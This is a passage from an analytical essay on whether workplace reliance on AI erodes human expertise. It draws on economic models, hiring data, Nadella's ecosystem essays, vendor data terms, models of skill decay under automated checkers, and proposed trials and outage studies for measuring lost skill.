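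Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it reduces supervision enough for an expert to run three projects in the time two used to take, the expert employs 12 novices instead of 10, and the best methods spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement. That evidence consists mainly of the disputed hiring records, which do not show who the juniors work for.

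In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), Orr, Tucker and Warren scored each college subject by how exposed its graduates' usual jobs are to AI. They found that initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the most exposed new graduates, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Lower pay does not prove that these graduates have worse mentors, but such moves would concern Ide.

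The main version of the model may overstate the importance of being near a good mentor, because novices in it have no other way to learn. If AI can spread the best experts' methods, as the customer-support assistant did, a novice loses less by not working for one of those experts.

### Two other ways for learning to decline

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as coming from the tasks people do, whoever supervises them. In this account, workers build skill faster when firms leave more tasks to them. Skilled workers become managers, who use AI to create new tasks for beginners. Cheaper AI therefore removes some tasks that people learn from and helps managers create others.

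When there is enough to learn on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms automate little, workers learn quickly, skilled managers keep adding new work, and cheaper AI makes the economy better off. In the other, firms automate heavily, workers learn little, and cheaper AI reduces learning further, possibly to nothing. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. Firms' profits are about the same in both states, so shareholders would have little reason to notice which state the economy was in.

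The remedies differ between the two models. Loans that let novices pay for their training would address the problem in Ide's model but do little in the other, where no single worker or firm can noticeably change how fast the whole workforce learns. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend a tax on profits from automating existing tasks and a subsidy, at the same rate, for spending on new ones. They warn that a tax on all AI could backfire, because managers also need AI to create work.

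Experienced people can also stop adding to shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. When they work something out for themselves, they learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge. For example, an engineer who traces an odd payment failure fixes the system and may leave a note that helps the next person. If an AI agent gives the engineer an accurate fix, the engineer has less reason to investigate and leave a note.

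Each person ignores the value of those notes to others. If people readily cut back their effort and the AI's advice is accurate enough, the shared stock of knowledge can eventually disappear, even though the advice each person gets remains good. People in the model are usually best off with advice of intermediate accuracy. Better pooling of what people discover always helps in the model, so a firm that recorded the causes of its faults, whether a person or the AI found them, would be less exposed to this loss. The model doesn't establish how much effort real employees would give up. Hiring records would not show the loss, since every engineer might still be in post.

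### A missing job is not yet a missing skill

Hiring records count people in jobs, but the worry is about what those people will be able to do. Nobody has compared the expertise of young people who entered work after 2022, or tried to, with that of earlier beginners at the same stage. Everyone who was in the payroll study's youngest age group in November 2022 is still under 30. Most of those in software would not be expected to be senior engineers yet, since a beginner may need five to eight years to reach that level.

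Some of the beginners who are not being hired now may be hired later. An analyst whom a bank would once have hired at 23 might join at 27 after working elsewhere, but the payroll data do not yet show whether this is happening. Others may learn the same skills at small companies, which the ADP sample largely leaves out. Firms that hire fewer juniors may also choose better ones or give each of them more of a partner's time, so a one-fifth drop in beginners may reduce expertise by less than a fifth.

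Payroll records can also understate the problem. A junior who passes every task to AI still counts as employed but may be learning very little. A firm that hired as many graduates in 2026 as in 2019 could therefore still have a never-skilling problem.

The records also don't show how many seniors firms will need. If AI lets one senior lawyer do the work of two, the legal industry could train far fewer juniors without running short of seniors. But if firms need as many seniors as before and the cuts in junior hiring last for a decade, a shortage will appear when today's seniors retire, and training their replacements from the beginning will take years.

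## Where AI resembles an offshore supplier and where it differs

In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted an essay on X, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, comparing AI to the first phase of globalisation. He says outsourcing in that phase hollowed out whole industrial economies while the GDP figures "looked fine on the surface". He fears that a few AI models will absorb every industry's expertise and turn it into a commodity. The essay drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

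Besides worrying about who gets the money, Nadella argues in the text reprinted in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) that a firm can hand over a task, or even a whole job, but "you can never offload your learning". His test of whether a firm has kept control is whether it can replace its general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up around that model. To pass, a firm would need its own records of how staff work with the AI, its own tests of whether a model does the firm's work well, and a private training environment where models can practise on its tasks.

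Suppose the ten-person software team has saved three years of corrected code reviews and a set of known faults for testing new models. It switches to a rival AI service, which finds as many faults as the old one. The team passes Nadella's test even if none of its engineers could still review a change without AI, because the test measures dependence on one supplier and reveals little about dependence on AI.

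Nadella also argues that people's knowledge becomes more valuable as a firm's AI improves. That may be true, but a skill can also become more valuable because fewer people have it. His plan relies on staff who can tell when the model is wrong, because the system learns from their corrections. A firm that stopped training such people would still collect corrections, but their quality would fall.

### The remedy is a Microsoft product

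Twelve days before the essay, Microsoft announced a service that does much of what Nadella recommends. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes how a customer brings its data, conventions and workflows into a managed environment, where models learn to do the work the customer's way. On the same day, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, launched seven new models in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026). Nadella's essay also uses the hill-climbing metaphor. The writer John Battelle, in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026), remarked that the proposal conveniently requires firms to rely on companies like Microsoft. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, called the essay's central line both a warning and a pitch.

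The commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and Microsoft has published some results. After tuning, the AI in its human-resources department successfully completed 87% of tasks, up from 13%. On the sales page *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own*, AT&T reports that a tuned Microsoft model beat OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at routine analysis of its 5G network and cost a fiftieth as much. Companies choose which results go on a sales page, so these are probably among the best cases. The results suggest that a firm can put some of its own knowledge into a model it controls, but they don't measure what the staff can do without the AI.

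A firm that followed this advice might trade dependence on a model for dependence on Microsoft's tools. Nadella's test should therefore apply to the platform too. A customer would pass only if it could move its records, tests and tuned models to another company's computers and keep working.

### The two kinds of supplier compared

The table sets a typical offshore manufacturer beside a company that supplies language models.

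| | Offshore manufacturer | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains the experience? | The supplier's staff, simply by doing the work | Possibly nobody, unless someone records the work and trains a model on it |
| Can the supplier become a competitor? | Yes, as the laptop contractors did | Yes, though business contracts limit what it may learn from a customer's data |
| How concentrated is supply? | Many firms for simple goods, very few for advanced chips | A few firms for the best models, more for older or smaller ones |
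| How fast can a customer switch? | Months to years | Days for a task it can test well, longer if it built its workflow around one supplier |
| Can a customer copy the capability? | Slowly, because much of it is tacit | At once with an open-weight model, but not with a closed one |
| Does the capability keep improving? | Yes, with practice and investment | Yes, often in large steps when a new model appears |

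The least obvious difference, in the first row, is that a language model is ordinarily the same model after reviewing a thousand code changes, whereas a worker who assembles a thousand laptops gets better at it. Offshoring therefore moves experience to another country. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that deployed models do not learn continually as people do. Their abilities change when someone trains them further or gives them notes from earlier work.

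When a team hands its reviews to AI, the practice it gives up may not make anyone else better. This is worse than offshoring in that there may be no experienced supplier to buy the knowledge back from. However, the team has the advantage of being able to keep the records itself, whereas a laptop brand could not keep what its contractor's engineers knew. Even so, a log may show that an engineer rejected a change without showing what made the engineer suspicious.

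### What suppliers may learn from their customers

Nadella returned to the subject in July 2026. The news agency ANI's report, *Reverse Information Paradox* (2026), explains that he reversed the economist Kenneth Arrow's idea that someone selling information may have to reveal it to make the sale, and so risks giving it away. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer pays money and also gives away know-how through prompts and corrections. The buyer has to tell the model a great deal for it to work well. He objects that suppliers reserve the right to learn from this usage.

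Two leading suppliers' contracts with business customers are stricter than that suggests. *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, shows that a business customer owns the model's output and that Anthropic may not train models on the customer's content. OpenAI's business agreement, in force since January 2026, similarly bars the company from using a customer's content to train or improve its models unless the customer separately consents (ConductAtlas, *No Use of Customer Content for Training*).

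According to ConductAtlas' summary of the *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, Anthropic may train on what people submit through personal accounts unless they switch this off. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a personal account may therefore expose information that the employer's own agreement would have protected.

These clauses make AI suppliers less like the contractors who learned to design laptops from the brands they worked for. They don't stop a supplier from entering a customer's business in other ways, such as by hiring experts or buying data. In September 2026 OpenAI added terms for ChatGPT for Financial Services, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*. A bank might welcome such a product, but a firm that sells financial analysis to banks might see it as a new rival, even if neither had leaked anything to OpenAI.

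The contracts also limit what customers may learn from suppliers. Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing models. OpenAI forbids using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Nadella calls it ironic that AI companies train on public data under fair use and then restrict distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

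This complicates Nadella's own advice. In December 2026, in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, he recommended that firms start with the most capable model available, collect records of good work, and use them to choose or tune a cheaper one. If those records include the first model's answers, the firm needs to check its contract before training a model on them. A small model that only processes one company's invoices may not count as a competitor, but a lawyer would need to confirm that.

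### Changing suppliers and keeping a copy

Nadella's example of a successful switch is Unilever, the consumer-goods company, which built a system with Microsoft to process trade claims. Unilever started with one of the most capable models and turned its own claims into a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. It then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on the benchmark at a fraction of the cost. Nadella imagines a firm adopting a new model on the day of its release and dropping it two days later because a smaller one is good enough. TSMC, by contrast, took about four and a half years to get from announcing its Arizona plant to volume production.

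Being able to switch AI suppliers quickly helps a firm only if it can recognise good work. Somebody at Unilever had to decide what a correctly processed claim looks like before anyone could compare two models. If nobody at a firm understands the task any more, it can change suppliers in an afternoon but won't know whether the change was a mistake. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to use outside knowledge, and the same is true of choosing who supplies it.

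A customer may also be forced to switch. According to ConductAtlas' summary of its terms, Anthropic may change its prices and may suspend a business customer's access without liability. AI companies also retire old models, so a firm that has carefully tested one may have to repeat that testing on its successor. In *The case for coming second (Semafor)* (2026), the consultant Mark Neely writes that if the leading AI companies keep matching one another, their models will become interchangeable and customers will be able to shop around. If one company gets far ahead, businesses that depend on its models will have a weak bargaining position.

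Open-weight models limit how bad the second case can get. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. In late 2026 the best of them were some months behind the strongest closed models. Once a firm has downloaded one, no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price. Offshoring has no equivalent, since an American laptop brand could not have kept a working copy of its contractor's factory.

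Suppose the review team handles 180 changes a week with its usual AI service and could manage only 50 without AI. If the service fails and the team has no backup, it loses 130 reviews a week. A backup open-weight model that let the team handle 150 would reduce the loss to 30. The team would need the hardware, someone who can run the model and some practice in using it, but arranging these is much easier than rebuilding the skills of ten engineers.

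A backup model also makes an engineer who can work without AI less necessary during an outage, because the backup covers most of the work. The team still needs that engineer just as much when the AI is wrong, because switching models won't reveal a fault in the payment system that both overlook.

### If the AI stays available and keeps getting better

Many people who use AI at work would reply that the lost skills are becoming obsolete. If an organisation can always get a model at least as good as today's, at a price it can afford, it has little reason to employ people who can work without one. People who reply this way are rejecting the argument's fifth premise, that the AI will sometimes be unavailable, wrong or expensive.

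The comparison with offshoring is fairly weak on availability, because an organisation can keep an open-weight model indefinitely. The comparison is persuasive largely because wars and shortages can cut a country off from its suppliers. A downloaded model is much harder to cut off than a shipment of parts, as long as the firm has electricity and working computers.

Whether AI will stop being wrong is harder to judge. Margondai and colleagues discuss METR's best-known measure of progress, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes successfully half the time. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019. But an organisation with no reserve skill needs a model that succeeds far more often than half the time. They cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model of exponential decay, in which the AI is equally likely to fail in each further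 minute of work. If *h* is the length of task it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

0.5^(t/h)

By this formula, a system that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. To reach 99% on the 16-hour tasks, *h* would have to become about 69 times longer. That takes just over six doublings, or about three and a half years at seven months per doubling.

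That is less time than a beginner takes to become a senior engineer, so the calculation gives some support to a firm's decision not to train one. But it projects from two regularities that may not last, and it covers mainly software and research-engineering tasks that can be marked pass or fail. A 1% failure rate would also be too high for some work. A bank that makes 10,000 such changes a year would still have 100 failures to find, and few people left with experience of finding them.

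### Calculators and compilers

People have given up skills to machines before without much harm. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. The details matter for a comparison with AI. In the 2003 review, Aimee Ellington found clear improvement when pupils could also use calculators in the test, and mixed results but no harm when they could not. In the 1986 review, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found an exception among average fourth-grade pupils, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained use.

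The clear gains were therefore in assisted performance. Unassisted skill mostly held up, but in classrooms where teachers still taught arithmetic and pupils still practised it. The fourth-grade result suggests that the tool can do more harm when pupils get it before they have learned the skill. An employer that gives AI to experienced analysts is in a similar position to those schools only if it keeps training its beginners.

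Evidence on other technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which habitual use of satellite navigation predicted a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. They also cite a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That may be because people in good cognitive health are more likely to use technology. General cognitive health is also a poor guide to whether an accountant can still calculate depreciation.

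In the 1950s many programmers wrote in assembly language, in which each line corresponds roughly to one processor instruction. Compilers, which translate a more readable language into those instructions, gradually took over this work. Most programmers today could not write a large program in assembly language, and the loss of this skill hasn't harmed their employers.

This worked because a compiler follows a published definition of the language and seldom makes mistakes, so programmers rarely need to read its output. If they suspect an error, they can usually test the program without knowing assembly language. The skill of reading and writing assembly code also survived among specialists who still need it to write compilers and operating systems or to look for security flaws, and other firms rely on these specialists without employing any.

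A language model meets only some of these conditions. A firm can keep a copy of a model, as it can with a compiler. But a model can give different answers to the same request, and for most requests nobody has defined a correct answer. Generative AI also does the composing that earlier tools left to people. Margondai and colleagues regard the claim that this makes it more harmful as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

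The precedents therefore fit some tasks better than others. If an AI converts a spreadsheet from one format to another, an employee can check the totals without knowing how to write the conversion, and the organisation loses little if everyone forgets how. If it drafts an unusual contract clause, a mistake may go unnoticed until a dispute five years later. A lawyer needs much the same knowledge to check the draft as to write it.

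### Hard problems with checkable answers

The view that AI does only routine work and leaves the difficult part to people is now hard to maintain. The laptop brands believed something similar when they sent assembly abroad and kept the design. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had failed to answer since 1859. Margondai and colleagues still list genuinely new problems among the areas where humans have the advantage, but they rely largely on tests from 2023 to 2025.

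Nadella argues that a firm does not need a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis to automate an ordinary workflow, and he thinks a better model already adds little to much everyday office work. Unilever's claims do not become more complicated when a new model comes out. So AI can be good enough for most routine work and also solve some of the hardest problems people have set it.

Mathematics, however, is an unusually favourable case for relying on AI. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can trust a proof they could not have found themselves. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. A bank deciding whether to lend to a new kind of business has no such check. The loans may go bad years later, for reasons that have little to do with how good the decision was.

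The need for reserve skill therefore depends less on how difficult a task is than on whether people can check the answer without being able to do the task. Cai makes the same distinction in a model of AI learning from workers, separating formal mathematics from work such as legal analysis. The mathematical results make it more likely that AI will also give good answers to questions nobody can check. But an organisation will still need people with judgement of their own to tell whether a particular answer is good, and it is unclear how they would acquire that judgement without having done such work.

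### Skills that no longer pay

The offshoring studies mostly pointed to weaker incentives rather than lost ability. A firm that uses AI may likewise stop building expertise only because doing so is no longer profitable.

Suppose keeping one more reviewer in training costs a firm $90,000 a year more than using AI. The reviewer would catch a serious AI mistake that would otherwise cost the firm $3 million. Training the reviewer pays if the chance of such a mistake is above 3% a year. If better models lower that chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $30,000 a year, and the firm sensibly stops training the reviewer.

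At that point the firm has not yet lost any knowledge. If the chance rose to 5%, the expected loss would be $150,000 a year, and the firm could resume training because its senior reviewers could still teach. Ten years later, when those reviewers have retired, the same calculation would again justify training, but the firm would have nobody to provide it.

AI makes this harder to manage than offshoring did, because a new model or price can change a firm's incentives within months, while training a senior engineer takes years. A firm that adjusted its training to each year's models might stop and restart several times before any beginner became an expert.

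The firm can reduce the problem by choosing which skills to keep. In his December essay, Nadella borrows a rule from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that searching for more information is most worthwhile where prices vary most and the stakes are highest. Nadella uses it to decide where an expensive model is worth the money. By the same reasoning, a firm would keep its staff able to work without AI where results vary, mistakes do serious harm and nobody else can easily check the work. The software team would probably keep that ability for the payment code but not for the layout of the help pages.

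## Tests that would separate a temporary gain from a lasting loss

A firm that wants its engineers to stay able to review payment code without AI needs a way to check that they can, because its output figures don't measure this ability.

### What each hypothesis predicts

When output rises after a firm adopts AI, at least four things could have happened to its staff. They may have kept their existing skills, or learned from the AI and improved. They may be out of practice but able to recover quickly. Or they may have lost a capability that the firm can't restore within the time and budget the task allows. The table shows what an investigator would expect to find in each case, compared with the firm's performance before it had AI.

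| Hypothesis | Assisted performance | Unassisted performance when the AI is first withdrawn | Recovery time | Unassisted performance on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with skill intact | Higher | About the same, perhaps after a few awkward days | Days at most | About the same |
| Gain with learning | Higher | Higher | None needed | Higher if staff learned principles, unchanged if they learned particular answers |
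| Quickly reversible loss | Higher | Lower | Shorter than the task allows | Lower at first, then back to normal |
| Lasting loss | Higher | Lower | Longer than the task allows, or endless | Lower, and possibly still low after familiar work has recovered |

Most firms record only how people perform with AI, which is the same in every row. A test on the first day without AI can distinguish learning from loss, but not a quickly reversible loss from a lasting one. To tell those two apart, the firm has to keep testing while people resume practice, which the withdrawal experiments did not do.

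Assisted performance can also lead a firm to overestimate how well individuals work alone. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, forecasts based on assisted performance overstated how fast people who had taken help would later work without it. The overestimate was 0.22 correct placements a minute, or about 6%.

The investigator needs to test people on unfamiliar cases because they may remember an answer without understanding it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this distinction for people who check claims with AI, and describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. Participants were more accurate with the AI's help, but the judgements they made before getting that help did not detectably improve over the four weeks. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI fell. The study had no group that went without AI for the four weeks,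 so boredom or harder items could also explain the fall.

An average for the whole firm could hide opposite changes in different groups. Among patent lawyers who used an AI assistant for three months, seniors did better on the final unassisted test and juniors showed no average gain. A firm should report its results by level of experience, and test teams as well as individuals. Riva and colleagues suggest checking whether coworkers can understand and apply a piece of knowledge, and whether it remains usable after staff leave or the firm replaces its AI system. The review team could test this by working for a day without the AI service or its payment expert.

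### Two firms with the same productivity

Suppose two firms each have a ten-person review team. Both teams reviewed 100 changes a week before they had AI and now review 180 to the same standard. Then the AI service stops working. Firm A's team is back to 100 changes a week by the second week. Firm B's team starts at 50 a week and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100 each week.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
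|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed per week before AI | 100 | 100 |
| Changes reviewed per week with AI | 180 | 180 |
| First week without AI | 95 | 50 |
| Fourth week without AI | 100 | 64 |
| First week in which the team reviews at least 95 | 1st | 23rd |
| Planted faults found in unfamiliar code, first week (70% before AI) | 70% | 40% |

A manager comparing the two firms' annual totals would probably miss the difference even in a year with an outage. In a year with a one-week outage, Firm A reviews 9,275 changes and Firm B reviews 9,230, half a percent fewer.

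Firm B's loss is reversible if the firm can wait six months for its team to return to nearly full strength, and lasting if the team has to recover that far within a month. The firm may still be better off for having used the AI, which adds 80 reviews a week, or about 4,000 a year. If the AI were permanently withdrawn, the firm would complete at most 500 fewer reviews in total than at its old rate before the team fully recovered. It would be worse off overall only if some of those 500 reviews could not wait, or if a fault the team missed did serious damage.

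### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Firm B's managers need not have been careless. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, show how an organisation that foresees a loss of skill can still choose it. In their model, reviewers look for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. They measure how well reviewers tell faulty work from sound work with an index called d′ ("d-prime"):

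d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. The index has to include false alarms because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors but flags half of the sound work scores 1.28, while one who catches 80% of errors and flags only 5% of the sound work scores 2.49.

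The square of d′ measures how much evidence the reviewers have, and the model adds up the contributions to it:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

The 0.25 is the value for people without specialist training. At that value, they catch about 13% of errors and flag 5% of sound work. All the figures that follow assume the same 5% false-alarm rate unless stated otherwise.

Suppose human skill is 0.48. With a poor checker, which contributes 2.25, reviewers catch 53% of errors, and training that adds one unit of skill would raise this to 64%. With an excellent checker, which contributes 16, reviewers catch 99.3%, and the same training would raise this only to 99.5%. The organisation therefore has little reason to pay for the training while the excellent checker works.

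Gan and Gan calculate how much practice and training an organisation would choose with each checker if it bore the full cost of every missed error. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
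| Middling | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Excellent | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the excellent checker is weakest in the first few periods after the checker fails, but it starts retraining immediately and has nearly caught up within ten periods. During failures it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the poor checker. Averaged over all periods, it misses 8.8%, compared with 15.0%. The excellent checker is therefore the better choice for an organisation that cares only about the total number of missed errors, but not for one that must never miss most of the errors in any week.

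Singh and colleagues found that firms invest less in human skill as AI fails less often. Gan and Gan hold the failure rate fixed and vary only how good the checker is when it works. Their result, that a better checker makes human skill less valuable, depends on people adding something even when the checker works. The result can reverse when a tool makes expert interpretation more useful, or when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and its checker is weak.

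Gan and Gan chose their numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any organisation. They assume that skill fades by 15% a period and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. Few customers would accept an AI service that was down so often, but a failure in the model can also mean that the work has drifted into an area where the checker no longer performs well. If failures were rarer, an organisation would have even less reason to keep people in practice.

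An organisation could instead set a minimum level of skill, such as being able to catch half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the example, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would have kept enough skill anyway. With the excellent checker, it adds about 15% to the cost of errors and upkeep. Accepting more false alarms during a failure is cheaper. If reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the excellent checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%. The review team could do the same by holding back every change that looks even slightly doubtful until the service returns.

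### Retraining after the failure

Gan and Gan point out that if a manager accepts a weak reserve and plans to retrain people when the AI fails, the retraining will not help with decisions the organisation has to make before the training takes effect.

In their example, an organisation needs a skill level of 1 for every decision and loses 10% of its skill each period. Training that begins when the AI fails first adds skill four periods later. The organisation therefore has to make four decisions with the skill it already has. If it starts at exactly 1, it has enough for the first decision, but its skill then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, it must start with

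1/0.9³ = 1.372

In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to add usable skill, the organisation needs to start with 1/q^(L−1) times the skill the task requires. At a loss of 5% a month, roughly the rate estimated for heavy assembly, it would need 1.76 times the required skill if training takes a year, and six times if training takes three years. Nobody has shown that office skills fade at that rate, but no firm would employ six times the reviewers it needs while beginners train.

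A firm can avoid this by having people in training before the failure. In the original example, trainees who had already started and added 0.1 each period would replace exactly what the organisation lost, so a starting level of 1 would be enough. A firm that stops hiring juniors gives up this supply, so it needs a larger reserve among its seniors just as they approach retirement.

The calculation assumes that people don't improve by doing the work during the failure, and that the work can't wait. Gan and Gan note that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can postpone the decision, suspend the service or switch to another good checker. A firm with a backup open-weight model would do the last of these.

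### Introducing the tool in random order

Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge design to test whether a checking tool weakens unassisted skill. Researchers would first test every team without the tool, then introduce it to a few teams at a time, in random order, until all had it. At intervals during the rollout, they would test every team again without the tool.

Suppose 40 teams take part and 20 have the tool by the end of the first year. If a busy season tires everyone, or the work gets harder, scores should fall in both halves. A larger fall among the 20 with the tool would be evidence that the tool caused the difference. The colonoscopy study in Poland could not make this comparison because all its centres had introduced AI. The random order also means managers cannot give the tool first to teams that are already improving. Analysts would still have to adjust for the date, since most of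 the later results come from teams that have the tool.

Even a clear fall in skill would not show that lack of practice was the cause. Gan and Gan therefore suggest a second random assignment, which gives some teams extra training to replace the practice they have lost. If those teams keep their skill and the others don't, lost practice is the likely explanation. The researchers would also have to check that the training taught people something, because equal hours don't guarantee equal learning.

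Researchers would plant known errors in work they had otherwise checked. They would then test the team with the tool, the team without it, and the tool alone on the same cases, and compare the results. In the example with the middling checker, reviewers catch 50.0% of errors alone and 91.1% with the checker. In units of d′², they score 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If the checker also scores 6.25 by itself, the reviewers are making full use of its output. If it scores 6.25 but adds only 4 to their score, they may be deferring to it even when they know better, or they and the checker may be relying on the same signs of error. Testing the tool on fresh cases could also show that it had deteriorated before anyone declared a failure.

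The tests would be expensive because each one is imprecise, so many teams would have to take them. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8, while the middling organisation would lose 0.37 in a period without practice or training. A standard calculation suggests that detecting that loss would take about 150 teams with the tool and 150 without. After four such periods the loss would reach about 1.2, and 15 teams in each group might be enough, though it would take somewhat more if teams lose skill at different rates.

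If each case took 15 minutes, a 200-case test would take each member of a ten-person team five hours. Testing 40 teams five times would take 10,000 hours, or $1 million at $100 an hour, not counting the cost of preparing new cases for every round. The firm would also have to delay giving a useful tool to some of its teams. This is a lot for one firm to spend on a research question, but an industry body or a large AI company could afford it.

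A staggered rollout is less useful for studying long-run effects, because there is no comparison group once the last team has the tool. If the rollout takes two years, researchers can't directly measure a loss that appears after five. The tests also give staff practice, so they may preserve the skill they are meant to measure. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing a different part of each team in each round. Some staff may also refuse to work without AI, as METR's programmers did, and they may be the ones who have lost the most skill.

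### Linking AI use to later ability

AI companies already have records of how millions of people use their products. Fan argues that these records show people using expertise they already have ("stock") but not whether anyone is acquiring new expertise ("formation"). She calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap. An expert and a beginner who ask for the same draft leave similar records.

Fan's example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with the company's assistant. She matched its data to the education that 670 American occupations require. AI use averaged 12–13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree and less than 1% in those that need little preparation. The records therefore mostly describe skilled work, and they don't show which workers were still learning.

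She proposes a study to close the gap. With the students' consent, researchers would link their conversations with an AI to their results on tests taken without it. They would record who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting in each conversation. They would test the students before they used the AI, soon afterwards and again after a delay, and the tests would include new kinds of problem. In a separate experiment, they would randomly decide whether the AI gave answers, gave hints, commented on the student's attempt or marked it.

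Fan recommends planning for effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which she thinks would require thousands of students. The simplest comparison of two equal groups would need about 3,100 people in total to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably, and about 800 to detect 0.2. Researchers would need more in practice, because students on the same course resemble one another and a program that sorts conversations makes mistakes.

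She also specifies in advance that the results would show harm if students who left most of the work to AI remembered less and did worse on new problems, with larger losses among heavier users. The pattern would have to hold after researchers allowed for differences between the students, appear at several sites and agree with the experiment. It would be evidence of benefit if students who kept the thinking for themselves did as well or better. The experiment is needed alongside the conversations because weaker students may choose to delegate more.

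In one of her pilot studies, Fan compared the assignment and exam scores of 181 university students who had AI for their assignments but not for their exams. They scored much higher on the assignments, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so she could not attribute the gap to AI. A firm would have the same problem if it compared its staff's everyday work with their results in a stressful unassisted test.

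A firm could adapt the design for its junior staff, for instance by linking records of their AI use to the results of unassisted reviews six months later. Juniors would have reason to worry that managers would use the results to decide whom to dismiss. Fan proposes giving control of such data to researchers who have no part in grading, and banning its use for important decisions about individuals. Without similar safeguards, juniors might refuse to take part or do some of their AI work where the firm can't see it.

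### Outages as natural experiments

Outages provide evidence with less effort than a trial, since they take the AI away without anyone having to arrange it. In November 2025, for example, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare interrupted ChatGPT. The customer-support outages were informative because every issue the agents resolved was recorded and the agents could not choose when the assistant failed. In many other jobs, people can avoid the tasks that would reveal whether they have lost a skill.

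In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days and keep a diary. Some participants put tasks off until the four days were over. One stopped polishing emails in English. Several underestimated how long work would take, and some found web searches more work than they expected. One student would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

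The output from those four days alone could mislead an employer in either direction. Output might fall because people had postponed work they could still do, or output per hour might hold up because they had done the easy tasks and left the hard ones. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not as lost skill. But all ten participants said that using language models had got in the way of developing skills, and a junior developer said he was unable to catch a bug. The study could not test either view, because nobody measured what the participants could do before they had AI.

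An outage may also have the same cause as the poor performance that follows it. If a faulty software update disables the AI service and creates unusual bugs, engineers face harder work on the day they lose the AI's help. For this reason, Gan and Gan conclude that real disruptions alone can't show that lost practice caused the poor performance.

Studies of even a well-defined withdrawal of AI can conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output roughly halved in the first two working days of the country's ChatGPT ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an analysis of Italian GitHub users that found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output. Less experienced users improved on both after losing access. ChatGPT may have been making beginners' work worse, in which case their improvement would be weak evidence about whether they had lost skill.

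A firm can avoid several of these problems by scheduling its own AI outages. It could pick teams at random, withdraw the AI for two weeks, block the obvious substitutes and assign the tasks so that nobody can postpone the hard ones. It could use results from teams that kept the AI to check whether the work had become harder that fortnight. Scoring the work of the teams without AI repeatedly over the two weeks would give a first estimate of recovery time. The firm would still need scores from before it adopted AI for comparison.

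### Industries that already require practice

US federal regulations (eCFR) require licensed operators at nuclear power reactors to stay in practice by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty.

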